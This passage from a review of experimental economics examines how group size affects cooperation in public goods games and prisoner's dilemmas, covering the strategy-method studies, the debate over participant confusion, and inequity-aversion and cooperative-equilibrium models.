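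People may also want their choices to look consistent, to the experimenter or to themselves. Someone who remembers defecting last time may defect again for that reason, which would hide a real response to group size. Pereda and colleagues suggest this as one reason they found no hump. For average cooperation to rise and then fall, a good number of people would have to defect in small groups, cooperate in medium ones and defect again in large ones, and they counted only eight people who did. The two weeks between sessions probably weakened people's memories of their earlier choices, but can't have erased them.

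The opposite bias is also possible. Only the group size changed between sessions, so people may have taken the change as a hint to choose differently. An experimenter can't tell from the choices alone which bias was stronger.

### Ten decisions on one sheet

Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, had the same people choose in groups of different sizes, although Pereda and colleagues later wrote that they knew of no earlier study of group size with a within-subject design. The 2002 study gave 32 students a handout with ten decisions, some for pairs and some for groups of four. Students had 25 tokens for each decision, worth 5 cents each if kept. They received no feedback, and a die roll determined which decision would count.

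Goeree and colleagues separately varied how much a token returned to its contributor and how much it returned to each other member. In some decisions, a token returned 4 cents to the contributor and 2 cents to each other member. Four pairs of decisions differed only in group size. The table gives the average contributions and the number of students who gave more, the same or less in the group of four, counted from the individual choices in the paper's appendix.

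| Return to the contributor | Return to each other member | Tokens given in a pair | Tokens given in a group of four | Gave more in the four | Gave the same | Gave less in the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 6 cents | 7.7 | 10.5 | 18 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 cents | 2 cents | 6.7 | 10.7 | 19 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 cents | 4 cents | 12.4 | 10.6 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| 4 cents | 6 cents | 11.7 | 14.3 | 18 | 8 | 6 |

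Goeree and colleagues concluded that contributions generally rise with group size. The exception is the third row, where students gave slightly less in the larger group. This was the only standard public goods game of the four, with an MPCR of 0.8. Nosenzo and colleagues also found that larger groups did not contribute more in the first round at an MPCR of 0.75, so the third row may be the best guide to ordinary public goods games with a high return.

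On the same sheet, the students gave less on average when a larger group had to divide the same total benefit. They gave 14.5 tokens when each token gave 12 cents to a single partner, and 10.6 when it gave 4 cents to each of three others. The contributor got back 4 cents per token in both cases, and 21 of the 32 students gave less in the larger group. Average giving was also lower in groups of four in two similar comparisons, where each token gave the others a total of 6 cents. It was 4.9 tokens against 7.7 when the contributor got back 2 cents, and 10.7 against 11.7 when the contributor got back 4. Barcelo and Capraro later found the same contrast between two games with different players, but here the same people tended to give more in a larger group when the benefit to each other member stayed the same, and less when a fixed total was divided.

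Far more of these students changed their choices with group size than Pereda's volunteers did. Only three gave the same amount in pairs as in groups of four in all four comparisons, and those three never gave anything. With 25 tokens, people can make small adjustments that a yes-or-no choice doesn't allow. The students could also see all their decisions at once and revise them, and they changed 57 of their 320 choices. Seeing a pair and a group of four on one sheet makes the difference in size easy to notice. This may reveal what people really think about size, or it may lead them to treat size as more important than they would if they met the two groups months apart.

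The appendix also shows that an average can be a poor guide to individuals. Nine students gave at least as much in the group of four in every comparison, and more in at least one. Nineteen gave more in the larger group in some comparisons and less in others. Some of these nineteen may have been weighing group size against the two returns, and some were surely just inconsistent. As in Pereda's experiment, nobody faced the same decision twice.

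### More partners to remember

In all of these experiments, people chose without knowing what the others in their group had done before. But someone with several regular partners has to remember how each one behaved in order to respond to each of them. Zajkowski, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation*, studied how people do this as a group grows.

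Each participant belonged to a group with up to five partners but played with only one at a time. In each of 180 trials, a randomly chosen partner appeared as a photograph of a face, and the two played a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperated, each won 30 points. If only one defected, the defector won 60 and the cooperator lost 30. If both defected, neither got anything. New partners joined in about a tenth of the trials. After about a fifth of the trials, the participant and the partner could each end the relationship. The participants thought they were playing with others in the room, but their partners were computer programs. The programs tended to cooperate with participants who cooperated, but simulated mood swings made them hard to predict.

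The number of players in each game therefore stayed the same. In a larger group, each person took turns with more partners and waited longer before meeting any one of them again.

Across the 83 participants in the analysis, people cooperated more and copied their partner's previous choice less often when their group was larger. Zajkowski and colleagues considered two explanations. Being in a larger group might directly make people more generous. Or people might use the same strategy in every group size, reciprocating what each partner did last time, but lose track of who did what as the number of partners grows.

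They turned the second idea into a model in which each person has a general tendency to cooperate or defect, a wish to repay the partner's last choice, and an expectation of what the partner will do next. The wish to repay is weaker when the memory of that choice is less certain. The strength of a memory after d trials is k^d, and the average estimate of k was 0.638, so 41 percent of the memory is left after two trials, 11 percent after five and about 1 percent after ten. With partners drawn at random, the average wait to see the same partner again equals the number of partners. A person with two partners will usually remember something useful, while a person with five will often have to fall back on their general tendency, which for most participants was to cooperate.

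Zajkowski and colleagues then compared how well versions of the model predicted choices, using a score on which lower is better. The version with perfect memory scored 14,296, and the one with fading memory scored 13,777. Adding a direct effect of group size to the fading-memory version raised the score slightly, to 13,788, so knowing the group's size didn't help predict people's choices once the model allowed for forgetting.

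If this is right, these participants acted differently in groups of different sizes but followed the same rule, which doesn't include group size. This would be like the first version of Marta, except that the participants' memory changes instead of their expectations.

Zajkowski and colleagues didn't assign group sizes. The programs were more likely to leave a participant who had recently defected, and after two defections in a row the chance of a new partner fell by half. People who were generally cooperative, or were cooperating at the time, therefore ended up in larger groups, so the link between size and cooperation may exist at least partly because cooperation made groups larger.

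One reported result also fits the explanation badly. If forgetting pushes most people towards cooperation, they should cooperate more with a partner they haven't met for a while, but on average they cooperated slightly less. The 23 participants who mostly defected did cooperate less after a longer wait, as the model predicts for them.

Zajkowski and colleagues also scanned the brains of 26 participants. Activity in the fusiform gyri, which help to recognise faces, and in the precuneus, which is involved in recalling past events, rose with the amount of forgetting the model estimated. But these estimates came from the model already selected in the comparison, and they depend on how many trials had passed since the last meeting. A brain region that responded to the number of trials for some other reason would show the same pattern.

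The experiment did not test what people remembered. Zajkowski and colleagues point out that people might become more forgiving simply because time has passed. They suggest showing participants each partner's last choice on screen. If forgetting is the cause, cooperation should then stop rising with the number of partners.

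## Whether contribution rules change or only beliefs about others

Zajkowski and colleagues inferred people's contribution rules by fitting a model to their choices. Economists often ask people for their rules directly, using the strategy method, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967 and Fischbacher and colleagues adapted to the public goods game. If experimenters also ask people what they expect from the others (their beliefs), they can see whether the rules or the beliefs change with group size.

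### Why people have a reason to answer honestly

In Zurich, the students first had to answer ten control questions about payoffs, and all of them answered every question correctly. They could take as long as they liked to choose their ordinary contribution and fill in the table. One student then threw a four-sided die to decide which member's table would count in each group.

This works like a game in which three people move first and the fourth sees their average before deciding. Each row of the table matters only in the situation it describes. If a student would want to give 5 tokens after seeing an average of 6, writing any other number in that row can only hurt, because the computer might then contribute that number on the student's behalf. A selfish student should write 0 in every row. Because the game was played only once, nobody could build a reputation by writing generous numbers.

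The incentive gets weaker as the group grows, because only one member's table counts and each person's table therefore counts with probability 1/n in a group of n. Gächter and Marino Fages paid 2 pence per token. In their groups of three with an MPCR of 0.4, a person who wrote 10 in a row where they preferred 0 would lose 12 pence if their table counted and the others' average fell on that row. The table counted one time in three, so the expected loss was at most 4 pence. In their groups of thirty with the same group return, the loss would be 19 pence, but the table counted one time in thirty, so the expected loss was at most about 0.6 pence.

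People may fill in a table more carelessly, or try to look more generous, when doing so costs them almost no money. If people in large groups are less willing to cooperate but also more inclined to look generous on paper, the two effects could cancel out and the schedules would seem not to change.

### The same students in pairs, fours and eights

Li and Noussair used the standard strategy method, so each student's table counted half the time in pairs and an eighth of the time in groups of eight. Each student had 20 tokens. The MPCR was 0.7 throughout, so a contributed token returned a total of 1.4 tokens to a pair and 5.6 to a group of eight.

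Li and Noussair sorted the schedules into types by showing a graph of each schedule to three students who didn't take part in the experiment. If at least two agreed on a type, the schedule got that label. The slope in the last row of the table is the number of tokens a person adds when the others' average rises by one token.

| | Pairs | Groups of four | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ordinary contribution | 4.9 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
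| Conditional cooperators | 30 (45%) | 32 (48%) | 32 (48%) |
| Free riders | 17 (26%) | 12 (18%) | 11 (17%) |
| Schedule rises, then falls | 9 (14%) | 9 (14%) | 13 (20%) |
| Other | 10 (15%) | 13 (20%) | 10 (15%) |
| Average slope among people who were conditional cooperators at every size | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contributions were almost 50% higher in groups of eight than in pairs, but the share of conditional cooperators and the slope of their contribution schedules barely changed. Li and Noussair concluded that people follow the same contribution rule in larger groups but expect others to contribute more.

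Of the 66 students, 44 (67 percent) had the same type at all three group sizes. According to the lists in the paper's appendix, these were 26 conditional cooperators, 8 free riders, 4 people whose schedules rose and then fell, and 6 whose schedules fitted no type at any size. The last six are weak evidence of stability, because two schedules can both fit no type and still differ from each other. Excluding them leaves 38 of the 66 students (58 percent) who kept a recognisable type.

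The other 22 changed type at least once. Five became conditional cooperators in larger groups. Three stopped being conditional cooperators in larger groups, but none of them became a free rider, because their schedules still rose at first before falling. Six had one type in pairs and in groups of eight but a different type in groups of four, which looks more like fluctuation than a response to size. Pereda's volunteers also went back and forth in their yes-or-no choices. Li and Noussair didn't repeat a size either, so we can't tell how many of the 22 would have changed type if they had been tested in pairs twice in a row.

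There is weak evidence that free riding was less common in larger groups. Eight students were free riders in pairs but not in groups of eight, and the reverse was true of only two. If each of these ten students were equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11 percent of the time. Li and Noussair found no difference in the mix of types, but their test compared the totals at each group size and didn't use the fact that the same students were in all three group sizes.

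These few students could have a large effect on the averages. Contributions rose by 2.3 tokens per person between pairs and groups of eight, or about 150 tokens across all 66 students. Suppose the eight who stopped free riding each went from 0 to 10 tokens, and the two who started each went from 10 to 0. Their changed rules would then add a net 60 tokens, about 40 percent of the whole increase.

### Working out beliefs from contributions

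Li and Noussair inferred what each student expected others to contribute from the student's table and ordinary contribution. If Marta's table has a 4 next to an average of 5 and an 8 next to an average of 10, and she ordinarily contributes 8, then she presumably expects an average of 10. This method works only for people whose contributions in the table keep rising with the average. A free rider's table has the same contribution next to every average, so it can't be used to infer what the free rider expects.

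They also write that the students' belief was correct, because contributions were higher in larger groups. But if the schedules stayed the same, the students were right only about the direction and must have overestimated the difference between pairs and groups of eight. With a slope of 0.78, a person has to expect 2.9 tokens more from the others to give 2.3 tokens more. More generally, if the average schedule is the same at every group size and its slope is below 1, only one average contribution can match what everybody expects. People with fixed schedules and fully accurate beliefs would therefore give the same average amount in groups of every size.

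The strategy method also gives people a reason to contribute that is unrelated to their own schedule. When a person's ordinary contribution counts, another member's contribution depends on it through that member's schedule. Fischbacher and colleagues noted that contributing can therefore be profitable if one expects that member to be a conditional cooperator. In Li and Noussair's pairs, if the partner added 0.78 of a token for each token contributed, the contributor would get back 0.7 × 1.78, or about 1.25 tokens, and make a profit. In a group of eight, one token raises the average of the seven ordinary contributions by only a seventh, so the same response would add about 0.11 of a token, and the contributor would get back only about 0.78 tokens per token contributed.

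This motive should have raised contributions in pairs, but contributions were lowest there, so it can't explain the pattern. If some students did have this motive, though, they expected even less from their partners than their contributions suggest.

Li and Noussair argue that students overlooking the group size doesn't explain why the schedules were similar, since their ordinary contributions did change with it. This is a fair point but not conclusive. Filling in 21 boxes for the third time in a session of about 40 minutes is tedious, and a student could easily repeat the earlier table while giving more thought to the ordinary contribution, which is a single number.

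### A table that counts equally often at every size

Gächter and Marino Fages wanted a strategy method whose incentive doesn't weaken in large groups. In their version, a separate draw for each member decides whether that member's table counts, with probability one half whatever the group size.

Their example has three members with 10 tokens each. The first is a conditional cooperator with an ordinary contribution of 5, the second is a free rider who gives 0, and the third gives 4. The other two give 2 on average, and the first member's table lists a contribution of 2 for that average. If the MPCR is 0.4 and the draw selects the first member's table, that member gives 2 and earns 10 − 2 + 0.4 × (2 + 0 + 4) = 10.4 tokens. If the draw selects the first member's ordinary contribution, that member gives 5, and the computer uses the contributions from the other two members' tables, which are 0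 and 2. The first member then earns 10 − 5 + 0.4 × (5 + 0 + 2) = 7.8 tokens.

The drawback is that the group no longer has one common pool. The first member's earnings may be based on the third member giving 2, while the third member's earnings are based on giving 4. Gächter and Marino Fages accepted this because contributing nothing is still best for a selfish person and contributing everything is still best for the group. They ran every condition with both methods to find out whether the old problem or the new one mattered in practice.

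They recruited people in the UK aged 18 to 25 on Prolific, an online platform for research studies. Each participant faced only one group size. Participants filled in a table with 11 entries, then played the ordinary game once with the same group size and returns, and guessed the others' average contribution. They earned a bonus if the guess was exactly right. The experimenters therefore recorded each person's contribution and belief directly and didn't have to infer them from the table.

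The first study, with 936 people, compared groups of 3 and 9 at a fixed MPCR. The second, with 1,200, compared groups of 3 and 30 at a fixed group return, because at an MPCR of 0.4 each token contributed in a group of 30 would have returned 12 tokens to the group. An earlier draft from January 2023, *Using the Strategy Method and Beliefs to Explain Group Size*, includes only the 600 people in the second study who used the new method. In February 2023, Gächter and Marino Fages added the other 600, who used the standard method. They published the full results that November as a discussion paper of the IZA, a German research institute. The IZA describes its discussion papers as preliminary work.

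### Schedules in groups of up to thirty

In the first study, about 81 percent of people were conditional cooperators and 5 percent were free riders. In Arizona, just under half were conditional cooperators and about a fifth were free riders. The difference may come from the participants, the online setting, or the classification, because Gächter and Marino Fages used a statistical rule instead of human judges. Li and Noussair mention a review by Thöni and Volk of 18 studies with groups of 3 to 5, where the share of conditional cooperators ranged from 41 to 78 percent. These shares evidently vary much more between experiments than they did between group sizes within either the first study or the Arizona one.

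The next table gives the average of all 11 entries in people's schedules, calculated from the paper's regressions. Someone who always matched the others exactly would average 5.

| Comparison | Standard method, groups of 3 | Standard method, larger groups | New method, groups of 3 | New method, larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 9 members, MPCR 0.4 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 3 and 9 members, MPCR 0.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
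| 3 and 30 members, group return 1.2 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 3 and 30 members, group return 2.4 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

All eight differences between small and large groups are smaller than half a token. The standard errors in the regressions also make a true difference of a full token unlikely in any of them. The two methods give differences in opposite directions in three of the four rows.

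The drop from 4.3 to 3.8 with the new method at a group return of 1.2 is the only one of the eight differences that is significant at the 5 percent level. One such result in eight comparisons wouldn't be surprising by chance. Gächter and Marino Fages also write that, under the standard method, people had significantly weaker preferences for cooperation in groups of 30 at the higher return. But the significant number in that regression is the difference between the effects of group size at the two returns. The drop at the higher return, from 4.3 to 3.9, has a P value of about 0.07.

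The share of free riders may also change with group size. With the new method and the lower return, it rose from 2.6 percent in groups of 3 to 8.6 percent in groups of 9, and in the second study from 2 percent in groups of 3 to 6.7 percent in groups of 30. In each study, that is about 3 people compared with 10. Two such gaps would rarely arise by chance if these had been the only comparisons, but there were eight, and these two were singled out after the results were known. In Arizona, free riders became less common as the group grew.

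Each person in Gächter and Marino Fages's study saw only one group size, so Li and Noussair's study of 66 students is better evidence about individuals, though Gächter and Marino Fages's more strongly supports the claim that average schedules hold steady over a wide range of sizes.

### One schedule and two beliefs

Gächter and Marino Fages explain contributions with what they call the ABC approach, for attitudes, beliefs and contributions. The attitude is the person's schedule. They predict a contribution by looking up the person's belief in the schedule, as Fischbacher and Gächter had done.

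The conditional cooperator in their example has a table that lists contributions of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 tokens for average contributions by the others of 0 to 10. Suppose Marta fills in this table both in a group of three and in a group of nine. In the group of three, she expects the others to give 3 on average, and her entry for 3 is 3. In the group of nine, she expects 8, and her entry for 8 is 6. The approach predicts that she will give 3 tokens in the smaller group and 6 in the larger one, although her table is the same in both.

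For most of their analysis, Gächter and Marino Fages replaced each person's table with its best-fitting straight line, which smooths out uneven steps. Marta's line predicts 2.6 and 5.9 tokens. In every condition, the most common difference between a prediction and the actual contribution was zero.

However, the predictions were far from perfect. If schedules and beliefs explained everything and the experimenters measured both without error, people would give one more token for each additional token predicted, and people with the same prediction would give the same amount whatever they believed. Instead, one more predicted token went with 0.56 to 0.78 more tokens given, depending on the study and the method. Among people with the same prediction, a belief one token higher went with another 0.18 to 0.41 tokens given. Predictions and beliefs, together with the return and the group size, accounted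 for between 42 and 55 percent of the variation in contributions. With the estimates from the standard method in the first study, somebody like Marta would on average give about 3.2 tokens in the group of three and 6.9 in the group of nine, a larger change than her table implies.

Fischbacher and Gächter had found the same extra effect of beliefs in groups of four. Gächter and Marino Fages suggest that beliefs affect contributions more when people have one particular expectation in mind than when they go through a list of possible averages. People may also adjust their guesses to fit their own choices. Psychologists have known since a 1970 study by Kelley and Stahelski that cooperative people tend to expect cooperation. If someone decides to be generous and then assumes that others are generous too, the belief will seem to have caused the contribution, even though the decision to contribute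 partly caused the belief.

Group size added little once the analysis controlled for schedules and beliefs. The estimated effects of being in the larger group ranged from −0.17 to 0.30 tokens, and none was significant.

The standard method's fading incentive mattered little. In groups of 9, the new method explained more of the variation in contributions (62 percent versus 45), but in groups of 30, where it should have had the greatest advantage, it explained less (43 percent versus 57). The comparison for groups of 30 is less reliable because the two halves of that study took place about twenty months apart.

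### How much beliefs explain

Here are the average beliefs and contributions in the ordinary game, again calculated from the regressions.

| Study | Members | MPCR | Expected from others | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| First | 9 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| First | 3 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| First | 9 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Second | 3 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Second | 30 | 0.04 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
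| Second | 3 | 0.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Second | 30 | 0.08 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Beliefs and contributions rise and fall together across the rows, and Gächter and Marino Fages conclude that differences between the games come mostly from beliefs. Most of those differences are related to the returns. In the first study, group size made no significant difference to either beliefs or contributions, so there was little effect of size for beliefs to explain.

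The last two rows are an exception. At a group return of 2.4, people in groups of 30 expected 0.6 tokens less from the others than people in groups of 3 did, and gave 0.6 tokens less themselves. Gächter and Marino Fages report no overall effect of size in this study, but the standard errors in their regressions give P values of about 0.001 for the drop in beliefs and 0.02 for the drop in contributions. The schedules changed less, by 0.4 tokens with one method and by almost nothing with the other. This is probably the clearest case in their data of people giving less in a larger group mainly because they expect others to give less. However, because the group return was fixed, the MPCR was also ten times lower in the larger group.

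Beliefs don't fully explain the effect of returns either. When the MPCR in groups of 3 rose from 0.4 to 0.8, people in the first study gave 1 token more but expected only 0.6 more from the others. Even if they had fully matched what they expected others to give, their higher expectations would explain at most 0.6 of that token. With the standard method, people's contribution schedules rose by about half a token in both studies, but with the new method they didn't change.

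The effect of the return on contributions is not fully established. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (Struwe, Blanco and Walker, 2024) found that a higher MPCR did not raise contributions in games that people played once. That study also used Prolific, and Gächter and Marino Fages attributed the conflicting results to differences in procedure.

Gächter and Marino Fages also tested whether group size affects how strongly people act on their beliefs. In the part of the first study that used the new method, being in a group of 9 instead of 3 changed a person's contribution by −0.80 + 0.245 × belief. Someone who expected the others to give 1 token gave about 0.6 less in the larger group, someone who expected 8 gave about 1.2 more, and group size had no effect at a belief of about 3.3. If this is real, people do use a different rule in larger groups,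 reacting more strongly to others, and the tables didn't show it. But the interaction was close to zero with the standard method and insignificant in the second study. Gächter and Marino Fages conclude that larger groups magnify the effect of beliefs, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one sample out of four.

All of this evidence comes from people who made all their choices before learning what others had done. Li and Noussair cite *The stability of conditional cooperation* (Andreozzi and colleagues, 2020), which found that schedules change when people play repeatedly, with fewer conditional cooperators and more free riders over time. A schedule that doesn't vary with group size in one session may still change with experience, and experience could differ between small and large groups.

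### Whether schedules reflect confusion

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, argued that a rising schedule may come from misunderstanding the game rather than from a willingness to return kindness. A player who doesn't realize that giving nothing always earns the most might believe that contributing pays once others contribute enough, and would then fill in a rising schedule for purely selfish reasons.

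People fell into the same types when they played with computers, where kindness can't be the motive, and individuals' choices with computers correlated with their choices with humans. People who misunderstood how to maximise their income cooperated more, and standard control questions didn't guarantee understanding.

People could apply a rule that comes from confusion in both small and large groups, just as they could apply one that comes from a taste for fairness. So the objection doesn't by itself undermine the finding that schedules stay the same. It is more serious if the table itself produces the rising schedule. *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?* (Katuščák and Miklánek, 2023) lists anchoring, along with confusion, among the possible reasons for conditional cooperation. Anchoring means that a number somebody has just seen pulls their answer towards it. A form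 with the numbers from 0 to 20 printed next to the boxes may lead people to give answers that rise with those numbers. Because the form is the same at every group size, it would then produce the same schedules in all of them, whatever people do when there is no form.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* with two experiments in which participants had to answer every question in a quiz correctly before starting. By the paper's measure, only 2.5 percent of participants in one experiment and 4 percent in the other misunderstood the game after the quiz. People still contributed when they played with computers, and Wang and colleagues suggested that these participants were following social norms out of habit or conviction rather than making a mistake.

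Estimates of how many participants misunderstand the game depend heavily on the question used to detect it. Wang and colleagues told participants how much the others had contributed and asked which contribution of their own would earn them the most. Burton-Chellew and colleagues had asked whether the best contribution depends on what the others contribute. Someone who understands the game should answer "zero" to the first question and "no" to the second. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74 percent of the participants in Wang's second experiment got Burton-Chellew's question wrong after passing the quiz.

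Strømland and colleagues think that some of these people believed their own choice could influence what the others did in the same round. This belief is wrong in the ordinary game but partly true under the strategy method, where one member's contribution is taken from their table according to the others' ordinary contributions. The method may therefore encourage the confusion that critics see in its results.

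Both sides cite a much larger experiment from 2017, in which Fosgaard and colleagues tested 2,042 people. About 40 percent answered a question like Wang's incorrectly, although they too had passed a quiz. According to Strømland and colleagues, the mix of types differed substantially between confused participants and the others. Gächter and Marino Fages cite the same experiment as evidence that the mix is mostly unaffected by misunderstanding.

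Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, added that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with a shorter quiz, so they couldn't show that their quiz reduced confusion. They also noted that wording matters. In an earlier experiment by Ferraro and Vossler, people playing with computers gave less when the instructions referred to donations instead of investments. Li and Noussair's instructions referred to an "investment" in a "project", which may have led some students to look for a profit. Wang and colleagues answered both critiques. In the title of their reply to Strømland and colleagues, they say that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

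*Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* (2023) tested the role of confusion more directly by telling some participants, but not others, which choices would earn the most for themselves and for the group. The information had no statistically significant effect on schedules, ordinary contributions or beliefs. If rising schedules came mainly from participants not knowing that contributing nothing would earn them the most, the information should have flattened at least some of those schedules, although people can read an explanation without taking it in.

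Some misunderstandings would also show up in the experiments on group size. If the students in Arizona had confused the group's return with their own, a contributed token would have seemed to return 1.4 to them in a pair and 5.6 in a group of eight, and their whole schedules should have been higher in the larger group. But among the stable conditional cooperators, the average schedules at the three sizes were almost the same. A misunderstanding unrelated to size would not show up this way. To detect that kind, an experimenter could have people fill in tables for groups of several sizes in which the other members are computers, so that neither kindness nor beliefs about human partners could affect their answers.

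## Explanations from preferences, perceived influence and shared responsibility

A contribution schedule records how a person responds to others, but not why. Marta may dislike doing better than her neighbours, want the garden to thrive, or feel that the weeding is somebody else's job. With any of these motives, she may cooperate in a pair and defect in a large group without the motive changing, because the payoffs change with group size.

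### Dislike of being ahead

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that many people dislike inequality, and dislike it most when they are the ones behind. Barcelo and Capraro asked whether this could explain why their participants cooperated more in a larger public goods game but less in a larger prisoner's dilemma. In the model, a person's satisfaction is

own earnings − A × average shortfall − B × average lead

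The average shortfall is how far the person's earnings are behind those of each other member, averaged over all the other members, counting zero for those who earn less. The average lead is how far the person's earnings are ahead, averaged in the same way, counting zero for those who earn more. A is at least as large as B.

Suppose everybody else cooperates. This is the best case for cooperation, since otherwise a cooperator also falls behind the defectors. In the N-person prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating costs c and gives the others b between them, Marta gains c by defecting. Each other member loses b/(N − 1), so she ends up c + b/(N − 1) ahead of every one of them. She cooperates if this lead bothers her enough:

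B ≥ c/(c + b/(N − 1))

With a benefit of 30 cents and a cost of 10, defecting puts Marta 40 cents ahead in a pair and 13 cents ahead in a group of eleven. She is therefore willing to cooperate only if her B is at least 0.25 in the pair and 0.77 in the group of eleven. If her B is 0.5, she is willing to cooperate in groups of up to four and defects in anything larger. A single-strategy model would mispredict her behavior even though her preference is fixed.

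In the public goods game, the pool pays everybody the same, so a member who withholds 10 cents ends up 10 cents ahead of the contributors, whatever the group size. For each cent withheld, she gains 1 − MPCR cents, so she contributes if B ≥ 1 − MPCR. At an MPCR of 0.5, B must be at least 0.5 in groups of 4 and in groups of 40. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) gives a different requirement, (1 − MPCR)/MPCR, because it multiplies the lead by the MPCR. That looks like a mistake, but this requirement doesn't depend on group size either. So inequity aversion fits the drop in the prisoner's dilemma but doesn't explain the rise in the public goods game.

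The model also predicts people's schedules, which is a harder test. If the others all give the same amount, someone matches them if their B is above 1 − MPCR and gives nothing if it is below. At a fixed MPCR, people should therefore keep their schedules as the group grows, as Li and Noussair found. But when Gächter and Marino Fages fixed the group return at 1.2 and went from 3 members to 30, the MPCR fell from 0.4 to 0.04, and the required B rose from 0.6 to 0.96. Few people would give up 96 cents to reduce their lead by a dollar, so conditional cooperation should have nearly vanished in the groups of 30. But the average schedule moved by half a token at most.

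### Concern for the group

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences*, suggested that people care about everyone's total earnings and also about whoever earns least. Barcelo and Capraro first tried a simpler version without the concern for the lowest earner, in which a person gives weight w to the group's total earnings and 1 − w to their own.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs Marta 10 cents and raises the total by 20 cents, whether the group has two members or eleven. She cooperates if 20w ≥ 10(1 − w), so w must be at least one third at both sizes. In the public goods game, contributing everything costs her 5 cents and raises the total by 10 cents in a group of 4 and by 190 cents in a group of 40, so the required weight falls from one third to about 0.03. This version correctly predicts the effect of group size in the public goods game but predicts no effect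 in the prisoner's dilemma, the reverse of inequity aversion.

The full version, which includes the lowest earner, correctly predicts both directions. Marta's cooperation raises the lowest earnings by 30 cents in a pair but by only 3 cents in a group of eleven, and this smaller effect lowers cooperation in the larger group. The table gives the smallest value of each parameter at which a person would cooperate if everyone else did. The full version's values are for people assumed to split their concern for others equally between the total and the lowest earner. The last column gives the average share of the endowment contributed in the public goods game and the share of people who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

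| Game | Members | Aversion to being ahead | Weight on others, total only | Weight on others, full version | Observed cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 4 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 39% |
| Public goods game | 40 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 69% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 41% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 11 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 26% |

Barcelo and Capraro were surprised that the full version needs a different motive for each game, but people do seem to have both motives. In two of Charness and Rabin's games, participants chose how to divide money between two other people. Many chose the division with the larger total, and others chose the one that was better for the poorer of the two.

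The schedules are again harder to explain. Someone who cares only about the total should have a flat schedule, because a contribution adds the same amount to the total whatever the others do, but most participants' schedules are not flat. The full version does somewhat better, since a person who contributes alone becomes the lowest earner. But in both versions, people should become much more willing to contribute as the group grows at a fixed MPCR. In the simple version, the weight required falls from 0.43 in Li and Noussair's pairs to 0.06 in their groups of eight, yet the students' schedules hardly changed.

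None of these explanations involves beliefs about other people. An experimenter could separate preferences from beliefs by asking people what they would do in the N-person prisoner's dilemma for each possible number of other cooperators. If the same people would cooperate in a pair but defect in a group of eleven when everyone else cooperates, lower expectations of others can't be the reason. Barcelo and Capraro asked each person for only one choice, which doesn't allow this comparison.

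### The cooperative equilibrium

In Capraro's (2013) *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, people care only about their own money, but before choosing they forecast what they would earn if everybody acted selfishly and what they would earn if everybody tried to act as a team. They then play to secure the higher of the two amounts. The model has no adjustable parameters, so its predictions follow directly from the payoffs. Barcelo and Capraro extended it from two players to larger groups.

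Take the prisoner's dilemma in a pair. If both players are selfish, neither gains anything. As a team, each would gain 20 cents, but the partner might defect. The model works out how likely that is from two quantities: the temptation, which is the 10 cents the partner could gain by defecting, and the risk, which is the 20 cents the partner would lose if both ended up defecting. The chance of defection is

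temptation/(temptation + risk) = 10/(10 + 20) = 1/3

A cooperator then has a two-thirds chance of gaining 20 cents and a one-third chance of losing 10, so the forecast is a gain of 10 cents, which is better than zero. The players rule out every outcome that gives either of them less than 10 cents, and the cooperative equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium of the game that remains. If both cooperate with probability λ, each gains 20λ cents on average, so they choose the lowest λ that gives each of them the forecast 10 cents, which is one half.

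In a group of eleven, each of the other ten still has a one-third chance of defecting, so the chance that none of them defects is (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7 percent. The forecast is a loss of 9.5 cents, so the predicted cooperation rate is zero. The same formula gives a rate of 17 percent in groups of three and zero in groups of four or more.

This collapse occurs because the forecast is based on the lowest payoff a cooperator could get if anybody defects, a loss of 10 cents. But if nine of the ten others cooperate, the cooperator receives 27 cents, a net gain of 17 cents. A forecast that used the actual payoffs in such cases would fall far less steeply with group size, and might not fall at all, because a cooperator's expected earnings depend on the share of others who cooperate.

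In the public goods game, the temptation is 5 cents at both group sizes. The risk is 10 cents in a group of 4, where full cooperation pays each member 20 cents instead of 10, and 190 cents in a group of 40. The chance that any one member defects drops from 33 percent to 2.6 percent, but because the large group has more members, the chance that nobody defects rises only from 30 to 36 percent. The forecast for the small group is 9.4 cents, less than the 10 that everyone gets by keeping their money, so the predicted contribution is zero. The forecast for the large group is 75.8 cents. If everybody there contributes a share x of their 10 cents, each earns 10 + 190x cents, which equals 75.8 when x is about 35 percent.

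Barcelo and Capraro set these predictions beside their results.

| Game | Members | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 4 | 0% | 39% |
| Public goods game | 40 | 35% | 69% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 50% | 41% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 11 | 0% | 26% |

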